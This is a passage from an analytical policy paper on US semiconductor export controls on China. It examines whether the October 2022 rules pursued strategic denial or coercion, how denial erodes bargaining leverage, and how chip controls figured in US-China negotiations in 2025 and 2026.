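Purchasing records could help settle how much the controls contribute to indigenisation. If the controls drive it, Chinese companies should have switched to domestic suppliers soon after each new rule, and fastest for the restricted goods. If Beijing's own programme drives it, the domestic share should have started rising before the rules, at a similar pace for restricted and unrestricted goods. The comparison would be imperfect because a company that expects more controls may also replace goods it can still buy.

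Hart reports that Chinese buyers avoid American chips even where licences exist. Both sides can explain this, since the companies may fear another cutoff or may be obeying their government. A better test would be what private companies buy when foreign chips are available again and Beijing leaves them free to choose. If many went back to Nvidia, the loss of access would look like the main reason they had left. If they kept buying Huawei's chips at similar prices, the domestic industry would have become competitive, but that alone would not show whether the controls had caused it.

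China built its solar and battery industries without an American cutoff like the one on chips, and it now supplies 80 percent of the world's exports of solar cells and 80 percent of its lithium-ion batteries. This supports the view that Beijing can pursue dominance without being provoked. Access to foreign knowledge also seems to have helped, since the solar industry drew on Australian research and Californian investment. But solar cells are much easier to make than advanced chips, so the comparison doesn't establish how quickly China would have built its own EUV machine if ASML had been free to sell it one.

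## Which goal the October 2022 controls pursued

The best evidence of Washington's goal is the text of the 7 October 2022 rule, what officials said about it, and how they later revised it. This evidence points to strategic denial of China, although Washington also coerced two allies to make the denial work.

The rule extended an approach that the first Trump administration had tried on single companies. In December 2020 that administration put the chip manufacturer SMIC on the Entity List and set a presumption of denial for items needed only to make chips at ten nanometres or below. Steinfeld, in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, calls this the most explicit step until then to treat Chinese access to advanced chips as a security threat. In October 2022 the Biden administration applied similar reasoning to China as a whole.

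### What the rule restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered fast chips, parts for supercomputers, supplies for advanced fabs, and help from Americans.

Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip met two conditions. First, it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, not counting exchanges with working memory. This rate matters because chips that train a large model together constantly have to exchange results. Second, its processing speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. A chip that performs 600 trillion eight-bit operations a second reaches this figure exactly, as does one that performs 300 trillion sixteen-bit operations.

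BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion calculations a second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). Exporters needed a licence for many ordinary chips if they knew the chips were going into such a machine in China. Without this provision, a weapons laboratory could have built an equally powerful machine from a larger number of slower chips.

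For fabs, BIS set a limit for each of three kinds of chip:

| Kind of chip | A Chinese fab was covered if it made |
|---|---|
| Logic | Chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with transistors that rise above the surface of the wafer |
| DRAM (working memory) | Chips with a half-pitch, half the distance between repeated features, of 18 nanometres or less |
| NAND (storage that keeps data without power) | Chips with 128 layers or more |

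Suppliers who knew their goods would help a fab in China make advanced chips needed a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary. Suppliers who did not know whether a fab made advanced chips still needed a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials and software. BIS also required licences for goods used to develop or build chipmaking equipment in China, so the rule affected Chinese toolmakers as well as fabs.

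Finally, American citizens, residents and companies needed a licence to ship goods to these fabs, arrange shipments or service machines there, even if the goods were outside US jurisdiction. A fab could therefore lose the American engineer who maintained a foreign machine, even if the machine had no American parts. Steinfeld reports that within days US suppliers stopped installing equipment and withdrew their workers from Chinese factories.

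New versions of the foreign direct product rule extended the limits to goods made abroad. According to CNAS, one of them prohibited TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese designers, even though no American company took part in the sale. BIS set a presumption of denial for most license applications but promised case-by-case review for fabs in China owned by American companies or by companies from certain friendly countries.

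### How a fixed limit widens the gap

Washington had previously tried to keep a roughly constant lead. Emily Kilcrease, a senior fellow at CNAS, described this policy at USSC's Economic Security in a Turbulent World conference: the United States allowed most commercial trade as long as it was confident of staying one to two generations ahead. Under such a policy, officials raise the export limit whenever the best chips improve, so the buyer stays about as far behind.

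The October 2022 limits did not rise automatically. Suppose that the best chip of 2022 performs exactly at the limit and that the best chips improve by a hypothetical 40 percent a year. The best chip is then 1.4 times as fast as the best permitted one after one year, 2.7 times as fast after three years and 5.4 times as fast after five. The best permitted chip still performs like one from 2022, so it falls another year behind every year.

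A limit on each chip does not cap a country's total computing power, but after five years in this example, a buyer needs more than five permitted chips to do the work of one leading chip. This disadvantage grows until China can make better chips than the ones it is allowed to import.

Under the October 2022 controls, a chip needed a licence only if both its processing performance and its data rate were high enough, so Nvidia could sell China a very fast processor that exchanged data slowly. It did this with modified versions of its A100 and H100, according to the Stimson Center. The October 2023 update removed the data rate from the test, so a chip could need a licence because of its processing performance, however slowly it exchanged data.

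Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had announced the change of approach three weeks before the rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project* (2022), he rejected the "sliding scale" under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, and said it must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. CSIS, in *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, called this part of the speech the administration's most explicit statement yet of its shift on investment and export controls. Washington could pursue such a lead without any concession from China.

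### The five tests

BIS cited China's military and surveillance uses of advanced computing and a 2021 intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade, but it did not ask China to stop any of this. It came closest to a demand when it wrote that China's ability to make advanced chips at home would be contrary to US interests. China could satisfy that objection only by remaining dependent on foreign suppliers, which is what a policy of denial would aim for anyway.

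The rule offered China no way to have the limits lifted. The only change BIS described was that it would replace its own controls with those of an international export control group if the group adopted controls on the same goods, and China would have gained nothing from that.

Chinese leaders asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo for relief from the chip controls when she visited Beijing in August 2023. McDonald (2023) reported in *Gina Raimondo's double message to China* that she refused, saying, "We don't negotiate on matters of national security." On the same trip, she complained about raids on consulting firms, an expanded anti-spying law and arbitrary restrictions on American technology companies. She said that China could show action by addressing any of the complaints she had heard from business, but she did not offer to relax the chip controls in return.

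McDonald mentions no specific Chinese offer, so the episode does not prove that Washington would have rejected a generous one. Still, a government using the controls to coerce China would have had good reason to state its terms when China asked. According to CNAS, the US position until recently was that such controls were strictly non-negotiable.

Washington gave China no chance to avoid the controls by meeting a demand. The limits on supplies for fabs took effect on the day BIS issued the rule, those on help from Americans five days later, and those on chips after two weeks. BIS considered the rule too urgent to wait for public comment and invited comments afterwards. Sullivan hinted at the controls in a speech but named nothing that Beijing could do to prevent them. The lack of a prior demand is weaker evidence about the goal than the lack of a condition for relief.

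BIS chose its targets by technical performance and left most older chips unrestricted. To protect supply chains, it also issued a temporary licence, valid until April 2023, that let foreign companies keep using Chinese plants to assemble, test and distribute restricted chips for customers outside China. The licence also spared those plants a loss of work that would have put pressure on Beijing without reducing China's supply of advanced chips.

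In October 2023, seven weeks after Raimondo's visit, BIS closed the gap that Nvidia had used. It also added manufacturing equipment to the controls and extended license requirements to more than 40 countries from which chips might reach China. Steinfeld lists the main changes of December 2024: controls on high-bandwidth memory, more than 140 additions to the Entity List, and two new foreign direct product rules. These rules helped bring foreign-made chipmaking equipment under US jurisdiction even if it had only a little American content.

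Raimondo said in December 2023 that her department had to keep tightening the controls because China tried every day to get around them (Taipei Times, 2023). Fudzilla's *Nvidia needs to stop redesigning chips for China* reports that she also threatened to control any chip redesigned to stay under a limit "the very next day", although BIS had taken a year to make the first such correction. Chinese conduct, such as helping Russia, affected some Entity List additions, but BIS set the limits on chips and equipment according to the technology.

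### A narrow military measure

Biden officials described the controls as a "small yard" of sensitive technologies behind a "high fence". Export Compliance Daily's *National Security Adviser Explains Delay on Outbound Investment Rules* (2023) reports that in April 2023 Sullivan called them carefully tailored and said they would stay focused on technologies that "could tilt the military balance". Raimondo told Vice Premier He Lifeng in Beijing that the United States did not seek to hold China's economy back. On this account, Washington wanted to keep these technologies from China's military, and the harm to Chinese business was a side effect.

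The rule gives this account some support. BIS expected fewer than 1,700 extra licence applications a year, although companies may not apply when they expect a refusal. The rule also tightened restrictions on 28 organisations already on the Entity List, including the National University of Defense Technology, which had built supercomputers that Washington believed were being used for nuclear weapons work.

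China's policy of military-civil fusion can explain why a measure with a military aim applied to every buyer in China. Earlier controls on Americans' activities generally depended on whether people knew they were contributing to a weapons programme. BIS argued that the policy made this harder to tell, so a control that relied on such knowledge would miss too much.

The military explanation accounts less convincingly for the size of the lead the United States sought. An army that only needs to stay ahead could have settled for a lead of a couple of generations, but Sullivan wanted as large a lead as possible. BIS also mentioned China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which goes well beyond weapons. CNAS objects that the "small yard" of restricted technologies contained those likely to matter most commercially and seemed to grow constantly.

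The official rationale is also weaker evidence of the controls' goal than it looks. CSIS explains that US law allows export controls only on national security or foreign policy grounds, so BIS would have had to cite such grounds whatever its purpose. Even if the controls were a narrow military measure, they would still be strategic denial, since the US would be demanding nothing from Beijing.

### Deterrence, hidden demands and bargaining assets

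Washington might have meant the controls to deter China, for example by showing what China would lose by attacking Taiwan, but it named no act that it wanted to deter. It cut off the most advanced goods at once. It could still have threatened to restrict the older chips and machines that China went on buying, but BIS made no such threat in the rule. Sullivan did say that export controls could impose costs on adversaries, and Steinfeld treats this as a goal of the chip controls on China. But Sullivan drew that lesson from the controls that Washington and its allies had imposed on Russia earlier that year.

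A hidden demand that China end military-civil fusion would explain why BIS discussed the policy at such length. Before Raimondo's trip, a group of lawmakers wrote to her that China did not intend to abandon the policies that had led to the controls, which could suggest that abandoning them would have brought relief. But in the same letter, quoted in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul, Lawmakers Urge Commerce Secretary Raimondo Abandon Chinese Working Group*, they insisted that the controls "should not be up for negotiation, period".

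BIS did not describe what ending military-civil fusion would involve or how anyone could verify it. According to CNAS, key Biden officials believed that US policy could not change China and aimed to defend American interests and shape the conditions in which China operated. If China had proved that its civilian and military industries were separate, BIS might have resumed licensing civilian buyers, although Sullivan's argument for keeping the largest possible lead would still have been a reason to refuse those licenses.

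The Biden administration kept tightening the controls until it left office, and by calling them non-negotiable it made them harder to exchange for concessions. The second Trump administration relaxed some of the limits and took a share of the revenue from the sales it allowed. This shows only that a later government found the controls useful for making deals, not that the Biden administration had intended them as a bargaining asset.

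Bauerle Danzman argues in *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026) that security commitments made through formal rules reduce a government's room to bargain. The Biden administration made many such commitments, issuing hundreds of pages of technical limits and compliance requirements in October 2022 alone. Officials who planned to offer concessions later would probably have wanted more discretion.

CSIS claims that governments have never treated export controls as bargaining chips. The relief ZTE received in 2018 is a counterexample, although lifting a penalty on one company is easier than lifting a limit on a country's computing power.

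### How Chinese readers understood the rule

According to CSIS, Beijing saw the controls as economic coercion aimed at hobbling China's technological rise. "Coercion" here means illegitimate pressure. An attempt to hobble China's rise regardless of what Beijing did would be strategic denial.

Chinese officials' requests fit this view. RTHK's *End sanctions on Chinese firms, US told* (2024) reports that in October 2024 Commerce Minister Wang Wentao urged Raimondo to lift sanctions on Chinese companies and said the boundaries of national security in trade needed to be clarified. There is no sign that he asked which change in Chinese policy would end the controls. Raimondo replied that US national security was not negotiable, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's Call with Minister of Commerce of China*.

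Beijing's view that the United States wanted to hold back Chinese industry in general explains why the rule covered civilian buyers and why BIS kept tightening it. But a government with that goal could have done much more damage by restricting older chips, most of which BIS left alone.

Some people in the Chinese chip industry welcomed the rule. The Stimson Center cites a partner at a Chinese investment fund who called the controls "great news", apparently because they would increase demand for domestic chips. The Chinese managing director of a major European chemical supplier called the controls a major strategic miscalculation for a similar reason. Boss Dai, a popular technology blogger, used the phrase *qia bozi* (stranglehold) for the dependence that Chinese companies now had a chance to escape.

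None of them treated the controls as an offer that China could accept. Their reactions do not show what Washington intended, but if it was trying to coerce China, it had failed to make clear what China should do.

*The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, an article in the *Journal of Chinese Political Science*, also interprets the restrictions as an attempt to deny China advanced chips and impose steep costs on it. The article uses a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other chooses the best response. Such a game can represent coercion, if the first player would undo the move in return for the right response, or denial, if the first player benefits from the move whatever the response. The article concludes that the United States wants to hobble China's technological ambitions, which is closer to denial.

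### Pressure on Japan and the Netherlands

American limits on equipment would have achieved much less if Dutch and Japanese companies had gone on selling comparable machines. Raimondo predicted that like-minded partners would come to the same conclusion as Washington, according to AJOT's *US Tech Battle With China Is Supported by Allies and Foreign Firms*. CNAS reports that Washington combined diplomacy with threats, some only implied, to apply US controls outside American territory if the Dutch and Japanese governments did not adopt matching limits. CSIS reports that BIS claimed authority over ASML's lithography equipment until the Netherlands introduced comparable controls.

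By the same tests, the US pressure on the two governments was coercion. Washington wanted them to do something specific, threatened to penalize them if they refused, and in the Dutch case gave up its claim when the government complied. BIS's promise to replace its own controls with international ones also fits coercion of supplier countries better than coercion of China, because supplier countries could help create international controls and China could not.

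The compliance condition may explain why the pressure worked. The Dutch government had a lot to lose by agreeing, since Bauerle Danzman estimates that nearly 30 percent of ASML's sales go to Chinese customers. But if it refused, Washington could try to block many of the same sales under the foreign direct product rule. Many of those sales were therefore at risk either way, and agreeing let the Dutch government keep control of licensing decisions. Washington's assurance was also fairly easy to believe, because BIS had little reason to keep claiming authority over sales that the Dutch government was already restricting.

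Pressure was probably only one reason for the agreement. CNAS notes that allied governments were themselves concerned about China's increasingly aggressive military posture, although trade with China also mattered greatly to them. Chinese companies stocked up before the controls took effect, and the Stimson Center reports that ASML's sales to China rose 64.8 percent in a year.

Washington could offer exemptions as well as make threats. In October 2022, the new rule nearly forced Taiwanese and South Korean companies to shut down their fabs in China. Washington exempted them, partly to address allied concerns and partly to avoid a sudden disruption to the world's chip supply. CNAS does not report that Washington asked for anything in return, so this was not clearly a bargain. But companies that depend on an exemption have reason to worry about losing it. The second Trump administration has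 limited the exemptions and reportedly pushed the companies to wind down their Chinese operations.

### Staying ahead or degrading China

The public evidence that the United States was pursuing denial is strong, mainly because Raimondo offered no terms when Chinese leaders asked for relief. This conclusion would be seriously weakened if American officials had privately offered, before 2025, to lift the controls in return for a specific concession. Evidence that some officials hoped to trade the controls one day would seriously weaken it only if those officials had shaped the rule.

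It is harder to say how far Washington wanted to hold China back. One possible aim was to slow China's progress and stay ahead of it, which the United States could achieve even if Chinese chips improved every year. Another was to permanently reduce China's capabilities below their existing level.

Sullivan's goal of a large lead fits the first aim, and so does BIS's announcement. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) quotes the announcement as describing a restriction on China's ability to buy and make "certain high-end chips used in military applications". Raimondo expected to update the limits at least once a year, which would be unnecessary if China had stopped advancing. Even her most absolute statement, "We cannot let China get these chips. Period", was about particular products. Martin (2023) reports that she made it while asking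 for more money to stop China from catching up.

There is little evidence that the controls aimed at permanent degradation. Sullivan spoke of degrading adversaries' "battlefield capabilities" over time, but he was generalising from the controls on Russia. The restriction on servicing is stronger evidence. A fab that cannot repair its machines may lose production it already has, so the rule threatened advanced Chinese fabs with more than a delay. But it applied only above the three limits, and BIS did not claim that the damage would be permanent.

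"Slow and stay ahead" is therefore the better description of the policy as a whole. That would not necessarily reassure Beijing. Under the older policy, China could expect access to better chips as American technology advanced. But if the goal is the largest possible lead, the United States would never be far enough ahead to relax the limits.

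## Whether one set of controls can serve both goals

A government that has chosen strategic denial may later want a concession from the same rival, and relaxing the controls is an obvious thing to offer. But the offer loses value as denial gradually makes the rival less dependent on the controlled goods, and making it also makes denial harder to sustain. How badly the two goals conflict depends mostly on how quickly the rival can replace those goods.

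### How denial uses up leverage

Coercion requires a target that still depends on the sender. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that a country is more dependent on a trading partner the harder that partner would be to replace if trade stopped, as *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) recounts. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, add that no good is strategic by nature. They list nitrates as a source of dangerous dependence only from 1914 to 1918, when a British blockade kept Chilean nitrates from Germany's explosives makers.

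A coercer wants the target to keep buying. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a study of Hungary's battery industry, predicts that states that control a hub will therefore resist their customers' search for other suppliers. The coercer also needs the target to believe that complying will restore supply.

Denial undermines both conditions. The sender needs the cutoff to last, so it cannot honestly promise to end it. A buyer that expects a lasting cutoff will pay for substitutes it would otherwise have found too expensive or unreliable. In December 2026, weeks after Washington restricted remote access to advanced chips, Tencent was considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to Chinese suppliers, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026).

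Under the compliance condition, domestic substitutes reduce the largest concession the target would make. Suppose the controls cause the target a loss of 100, and its chance of suffering them is 0.8 higher if it refuses than if it complies. The largest concession it would make is then 80. If substitutes reduce the loss to 40, the largest concession falls to 32, even though the controls are as strict as before and the promise to lift them is just as believable. The loss would fall to 40 in about four years if substitutes removed a fifth of what remained each year. Making the threat certain and the promise fully trusted would then raise the largest concession only to 40, so greater credibility can't make up the difference.

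The ceiling is the most the target would give, and the sender will usually get less because it also wants the dispute to end. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models this with a standard bargaining solution in which both sides gain equally from an agreement. Let *L* be the target's loss while the dispute lasts, *M* the sender's own loss, and *x* the concession. An agreement that ends the dispute at once is worth *L* − *x* to the target and *M* + *x* to the sender. Setting the two equal gives

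*x* = (*L* − *M*) / 2

If *M* stays at 30 while *L* falls from 100 to 40, the concession the sender can obtain falls from 35 to 5. It shrinks by six-sevenths because the sender's own losses have not fallen along with the target's. If *M* were above 40, the sender would have to make a concession to the target to settle.

In the model, the public may also tolerate some shortage before blaming its leaders, which lowers *L* further. An opinion piece in Fortune (2025) argues that the controls have made chips a matter of national pride in China, and doubts that American companies would regain their market share if Washington reversed the controls. One reason, according to *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026), is that Beijing knows Washington could restrict advanced chips again at any time, so a temporary pause does not change its plans.

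For AI chips, however, this process has not gone very far. *L* can also rise if foreign chips improve faster than domestic ones. David Feith told Congress that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that American chips still provide about two-thirds of the AI computing power available to China. After four years of denial, Washington therefore still has plenty to bargain with in advanced chips. It has less in older ones, where Bresnick finds Chinese manufacturers increasingly competitive.

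The strictness of the controls may matter too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls can backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation, while very lenient ones let the rival keep evading them. That favours a middle course, but to find it, officials would need to know how Chinese companies respond to each tightening, which supporters and critics of the controls dispute.

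### What bargaining costs a policy of denial

Using controls for coercion also interferes with denial. Once a government has shown that it will trade a control away, others have reason to wait for it to do so.

Beijing may hold out if it expects Washington to relax the controls anyway, perhaps because a company has lobbied for it or a president wants a successful summit. Suppose this expectation lowers Beijing's estimate of the chance of suffering the controls after refusing from 0.9 to 0.6, while the chance after complying stays at 0.1. If the controls would cause a loss of 100, the largest loss Beijing would accept from complying falls from 80 to 50.

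Beijing can also demand relief from the controls in exchange for ending its own pressure. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, written after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 in July 2025, concluded that Beijing might as well press for more now that technology controls were negotiable. Just Security's *Trump's Chip Strategy Needs Recalibration* says that Xi Jinping left his meeting with President Trump in Busan that autumn knowing that the United States would trade away even security controls if offered enough in return.

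When companies see a prospect of relief, they lobby for it and buy quickly when it comes. In a letter to the *Wall Street Journal*, FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, recalled that Chinese firms had stockpiled Nvidia's A800 and H800 before BIS closed the gap that allowed their sale. Such stockpiling weakens the sender's denial somewhat, and buyers who expect the opening to close become little more dependent on the sender.

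Allies have to decide whether to share the cost of controls that Washington might abandon. Suppose an allied country's companies would lose sales worth 10 by matching American limits, and its government values the security benefit at 15 if the limits last and at nothing if Washington trades them away. The government should join only if it thinks the limits have more than a two-thirds chance of lasting. Chatham House reports that changes in American policy have made it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. In early 2026 Washington reopened sales of the H200 chip while Congress considered restricting rented computing power, which sent mixed signals about American aims, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

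### Selling older chips and withholding newer ones

One way to combine the goals is to let China buy chips good enough to keep it from switching suppliers but not good enough to let it catch up. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the H20 policy this way. Rabello (2025, *Lutnick*) reported that he wanted to sell China only America's "fourth best" chip, but enough of them to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

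Selling older chips to China serves coercion by maintaining a supply that Washington could later cut off, while withholding the most advanced chips serves denial. This approach assumes that Chinese buyers will choose a foreign chip that is somewhat better than Huawei's, and that Huawei will improve more slowly without those sales.

Rhodium Group points out that if Washington permits better exports whenever Chinese chips improve, Beijing has an added incentive to support its own chipmakers, because their progress also brings better imports. A fixed limit avoids this problem, but Huawei's chips can eventually surpass it, and then nobody in China needs the permitted chip.

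The design can also fail as denial, because an older or weaker chip may still be good at some important tasks. The H20 was a poor choice for training large models, but its strong memory suited it to inference, which means running models that are already trained. Beijing wants to spread AI through manufacturing and logistics, and Rhodium Group says the shortage of inference capacity is arguably the more immediate obstacle to that.

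In an August 2025 letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) proposed combining a "rolling technical threshold" for individual chips with a limit on China's total computing power. The committee wanted to keep China reliant on American hardware while still restricting its most advanced AI.

The proposal would probably work best while China makes few chips of its own. Suppose the limit on the total is 50 units. If Chinese fabs supply 20, Washington can allow sales of 30, which gives American chips 60 percent of the total. If Chinese fabs supply 40, it can allow only 10, or 20 percent. Washington could raise the limit to preserve China's dependence, but that would give up some denial. If Chinese fabs could exceed the limit by themselves, Washington could stop them only by restricting their equipment.

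### Withholding equipment and selling chips

Under another design, Washington would restrict chipmaking equipment to keep China from making advanced chips, but would let China buy them. Just Security's article on Trump's strategy favours a version of this that would still restrict some advanced chips for military uses. It argues that nobody can smuggle the machines, and that rules on finished chips need constant revision because designers keep working round them.

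This is the most coherent of the combined designs, because denying China the equipment slows the substitution that weakens Washington's position on chips. In the earlier example, if equipment controls held China's loss from a chip cutoff at 80 instead of letting it fall to 40, the ceiling on a concession would be 64 instead of 32. Nvidia would also benefit, since Huawei cannot compete with it without factories.

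The design assumes that China will need a long time to build the machines itself. Pottinger, in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, shows how much Washington and its partners would have to control for this to hold. Chinese toolmakers such as NAURA and AMEC buy power supplies, vacuum systems and other components from American, Japanese and European firms. If the controls cover only finished machines, these companies can use foreign parts to build competing ones. Beijing is also helping them find customers. Bresnick reports that it has told Chinese fabs to buy half their tools from domestic manufacturers.

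The obvious drawback is that China gets the chips. A government that cares most about how much computing power China has in the next two years would gain little from making sure they are American.

Allies might also object. ASML and Tokyo Electron would lose machine sales while Nvidia kept selling processors to the same country, and the Dutch and Japanese governments could reasonably ask why their companies should pay for a policy that benefits an American one.

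Washington would also have to keep the equipment controls out of its negotiations. Rhodium Group calls such controls "foundational" and separates them from "transactional" ones, such as the brief restrictions on chip-design software in 2025. In *Resilience Without Decoupling*, Mayar (2026) also wants to confine denial to a few chokepoints and preserve civilian trade where the security case for restriction is weak. Officials have blurred the distinction between the two kinds of controls. Lutnick suggested that Washington had allowed the H20 in return for rare-earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate that there would be no such exchange. If Beijing can't tell which controls are negotiable, it has good reason to seek concessions on all of them.

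### Holding a wider cutoff in reserve

Pottinger, who worked in the White House during the first Trump administration, wants to use China's dependence on imported chips to deter an attack on Taiwan. He proposes that Washington and its partners restrict chipmaking tools and components, including equipment for chips as old as the 28-nanometre generation. China would then have to keep importing many of its chips, and its leaders would know that a war could end those imports.

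Pottinger compares chips to oil and says the aim is to prevent China from becoming the OPEC (the oil exporters' cartel) of chips, not to stop it from buying them. He thinks Xi would be acting out of optimism if he decided to attack Taiwan, and that the prospect of a supply shock might make him less optimistic. But Pottinger does not expect chips to be the main factor in that decision. He also doubts the idea, popular in Taiwan, that its fabs already act as a "silicon shield" because China would suffer if they were destroyed.

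This design supports a deterrent threat by denying China tools, and it assumes that China will be slow to develop substitutes. Pottinger acknowledges that export controls tend to delay an adversary's progress without preventing it. Unless partners keep finding new tools to withhold, the deterrent will weaken as Chinese production grows. The deterrent also acts slowly once a war begins, since chips already in Chinese data centres would continue to work.

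Under the compliance condition, the threat of a cutoff also weakens as China becomes more likely to lose its chip imports even if it keeps the peace. Suppose China would lose 100 from a full cutoff, and expects one with a chance of 0.95 if it attacks and 0.1 if it does not. The threat then outweighs any net gain from war worth less than 85. If Washington keeps tightening its controls in peacetime and the chance of a cutoff without an attack rises to 0.5, the threat outweighs only gains worth less than 45.

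CNAS's *Why the United States Needs Economic Coercion Doctrine* (2026) recommends treating chip controls as tools of long-term "shaping" and deterrence instead of short-term compellence. Shaping means changing markets and institutions to make one's own side less vulnerable. A government can pursue both shaping and deterrence, but it can no longer threaten a restriction once it has imposed it for shaping. The commentary also recommends that officials state in advance the conditions for escalation and relief. This would help because China could then see which restrictions depended on its conduct.

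ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* mentions the argument that keeping China dependent on chips made by TSMC may lower the risk to Taiwan. That argument would favour selling China more of TSMC's advanced chips, which contradicts a policy of withholding them.

### Trading limits on both sides

Washington and Beijing could also negotiate limits that bind them both, as governments do in arms control. The closest example so far is the one-year truce of 2025, in which each suspended some of its export controls. Camba notes that the truce did not change either side's underlying dependence.

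Such a truce serves coercion, because each side holds back to avoid being hurt by the other. It is stable only while both countries make substitutions at a similar pace. Under the bargaining formula, if each would lose 100 from a renewed dispute, neither can extract a concession. If after a year the United States would lose 70 and China 90, the United States could expect a concession of 10 and would have a reason to reopen the terms.

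Camba argues that each use of a chokepoint weakens it, citing new rare-earth projects in Canada, Australia and Norway that Chinese pressure has encouraged. He expects American chip controls to last longer, but Chinese companies are also looking for alternatives, so this depends on the best foreign chips staying ahead of those alternatives.

A more ambitious agreement might limit what both countries do with advanced chips, for instance by capping the computing power used to train any one model. Washington would supply China with chips up to the agreed level. It would achieve some of the limits on Chinese AI that it seeks through denial, but with China's consent and in return for limiting its own developers. This would not be strategic denial in the strict sense, because China could keep its supply by honouring the agreement.

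To verify an agreement, each side would need to know where the other's chips were. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains that registering chips and monitoring the supply chain are feasible only because so few firms make advanced chips. If denial encourages China to build a separate industry, a growing share of its chips will come from fabs that no foreign government can monitor without Beijing's permission. An agreement would therefore be easiest to verify before China replaces its foreign suppliers, which is also when American supporters of denial have the most to give up.

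### The argument over dependence on American chips

The designs that involve selling chips provide leverage only if the sales keep China dependent. Supporters think they will, largely because of software. Nvidia has spent almost two decades developing CUDA, a platform that lets programmers use its processors, and has built up large libraries of code for it. An engineer who moves to Huawei's chips has to give up much of this. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* accepts that the software makes customers slow to leave and directs Chinese spending towards American companies, but rejects the conclusion that sales will keep China dependent.

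Supporters also value the revenue, which Camba argues helps pay for the next generation of American chips. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, makes a related argument in *Trump takes a new cut of American tech profits*. He says controls on advanced chips give Chinese companies "an imperative" to make their own, which could then become standard in China and in countries that buy Chinese technology.

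Critics reply that Beijing itself limits China's dependence on American chips. According to FDD, after Washington licensed the H20, Beijing told companies to favour domestic chips. The historian Chris Miller recounts that it also ordered regulators to look for "loopholes and back doors" in Nvidia's products. Rhodium Group adds that energy-efficiency rules from 2024 technically barred new H20 installations, although Beijing might not enforce them. More recently, Bresnick reports, Beijing instructed data-centre operators to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. Nvidia could not win most of that market, however good its chips were.

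Bresnick describes Beijing's strategy as using foreign chips now while investing in domestic ones. EconoTimes gives a similar account, based on an article by Jeff Smith of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Smith says Beijing has repeatedly blocked and then allowed Nvidia imports since mid-2025 because Huawei wants protection while AI developers need the better chips. If that is right, Beijing will accept dependence on foreign chips while it is short of computing power and end it when the shortage ends.

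Critics also reply that the chips make China more capable whether or not they make it dependent. Just Security's article on dependence compares a chip to a generator, whose maker has no control over what the owner powers with it. It also notes that two leading AI developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, moved most of their work from Nvidia's processors to others, though no government told them to. Chinese developers have a stronger reason to do the same. Besides obtaining American chips itself, the Chinese army could benefit from models trained on them, such as DeepSeek's, according to Bresnick.

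The dispute depends on whether an Nvidia chip sold in China replaces a Huawei chip or adds to China's supply. Huawei acknowledged in September 2026 that it could not make enough AI chips to meet domestic demand, according to EconoTimes. While that remains true, Huawei can sell whatever it makes, so most American chips add to China's total. Huawei's apparent strength has also depended partly on foreign suppliers. In December 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP cited an analysis that found TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix had made critical components of Huawei's flagship 910C.

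American chips would take more business from Huawei once Huawei had spare capacity, but by then Beijing could exclude Nvidia and lose much less by doing so. The claim that sales provide lasting leverage is therefore the weakest part of the case for selling. The revenue argument is stronger, because Nvidia keeps the money whatever Beijing does later, but revenue doesn't coerce China or deny it anything.

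Chinese developers can also depend on American chips without legal sales. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. This supports the claim that Chinese developers badly want American hardware. But Washington can hardly offer smuggled chips as a reward, and if it threatened to cut them off, it would only be threatening to enforce existing law.

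Just Security's article on dependence recommends renting computing power to China or selling it American AI models instead of relying on chip sales. The Institute for Progress estimates that leased foreign data centres provide 23 percent of China's AI computing power, compared with 18 percent from legal purchases of American chips. When Washington restricted the leases in November 2026, it strengthened denial but gave up some of the dependence it could most easily switch on and off. It could still license the leases again as part of a bargain, but the offer would be worth less to any company that had already moved its spending to Huawei.

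## Chip controls in US-China negotiations, 2025 to 2026

From the spring of 2025, the Trump administration bargained with export controls, which the Biden administration had called non-negotiable. It traded some controls for access to Chinese rare earths, but it had imposed most of those controls only weeks earlier. When it let China buy better AI chips, it collected a share of Nvidia's revenue, and Beijing seems to have given little or nothing in return.

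### Rare earths and the London talks

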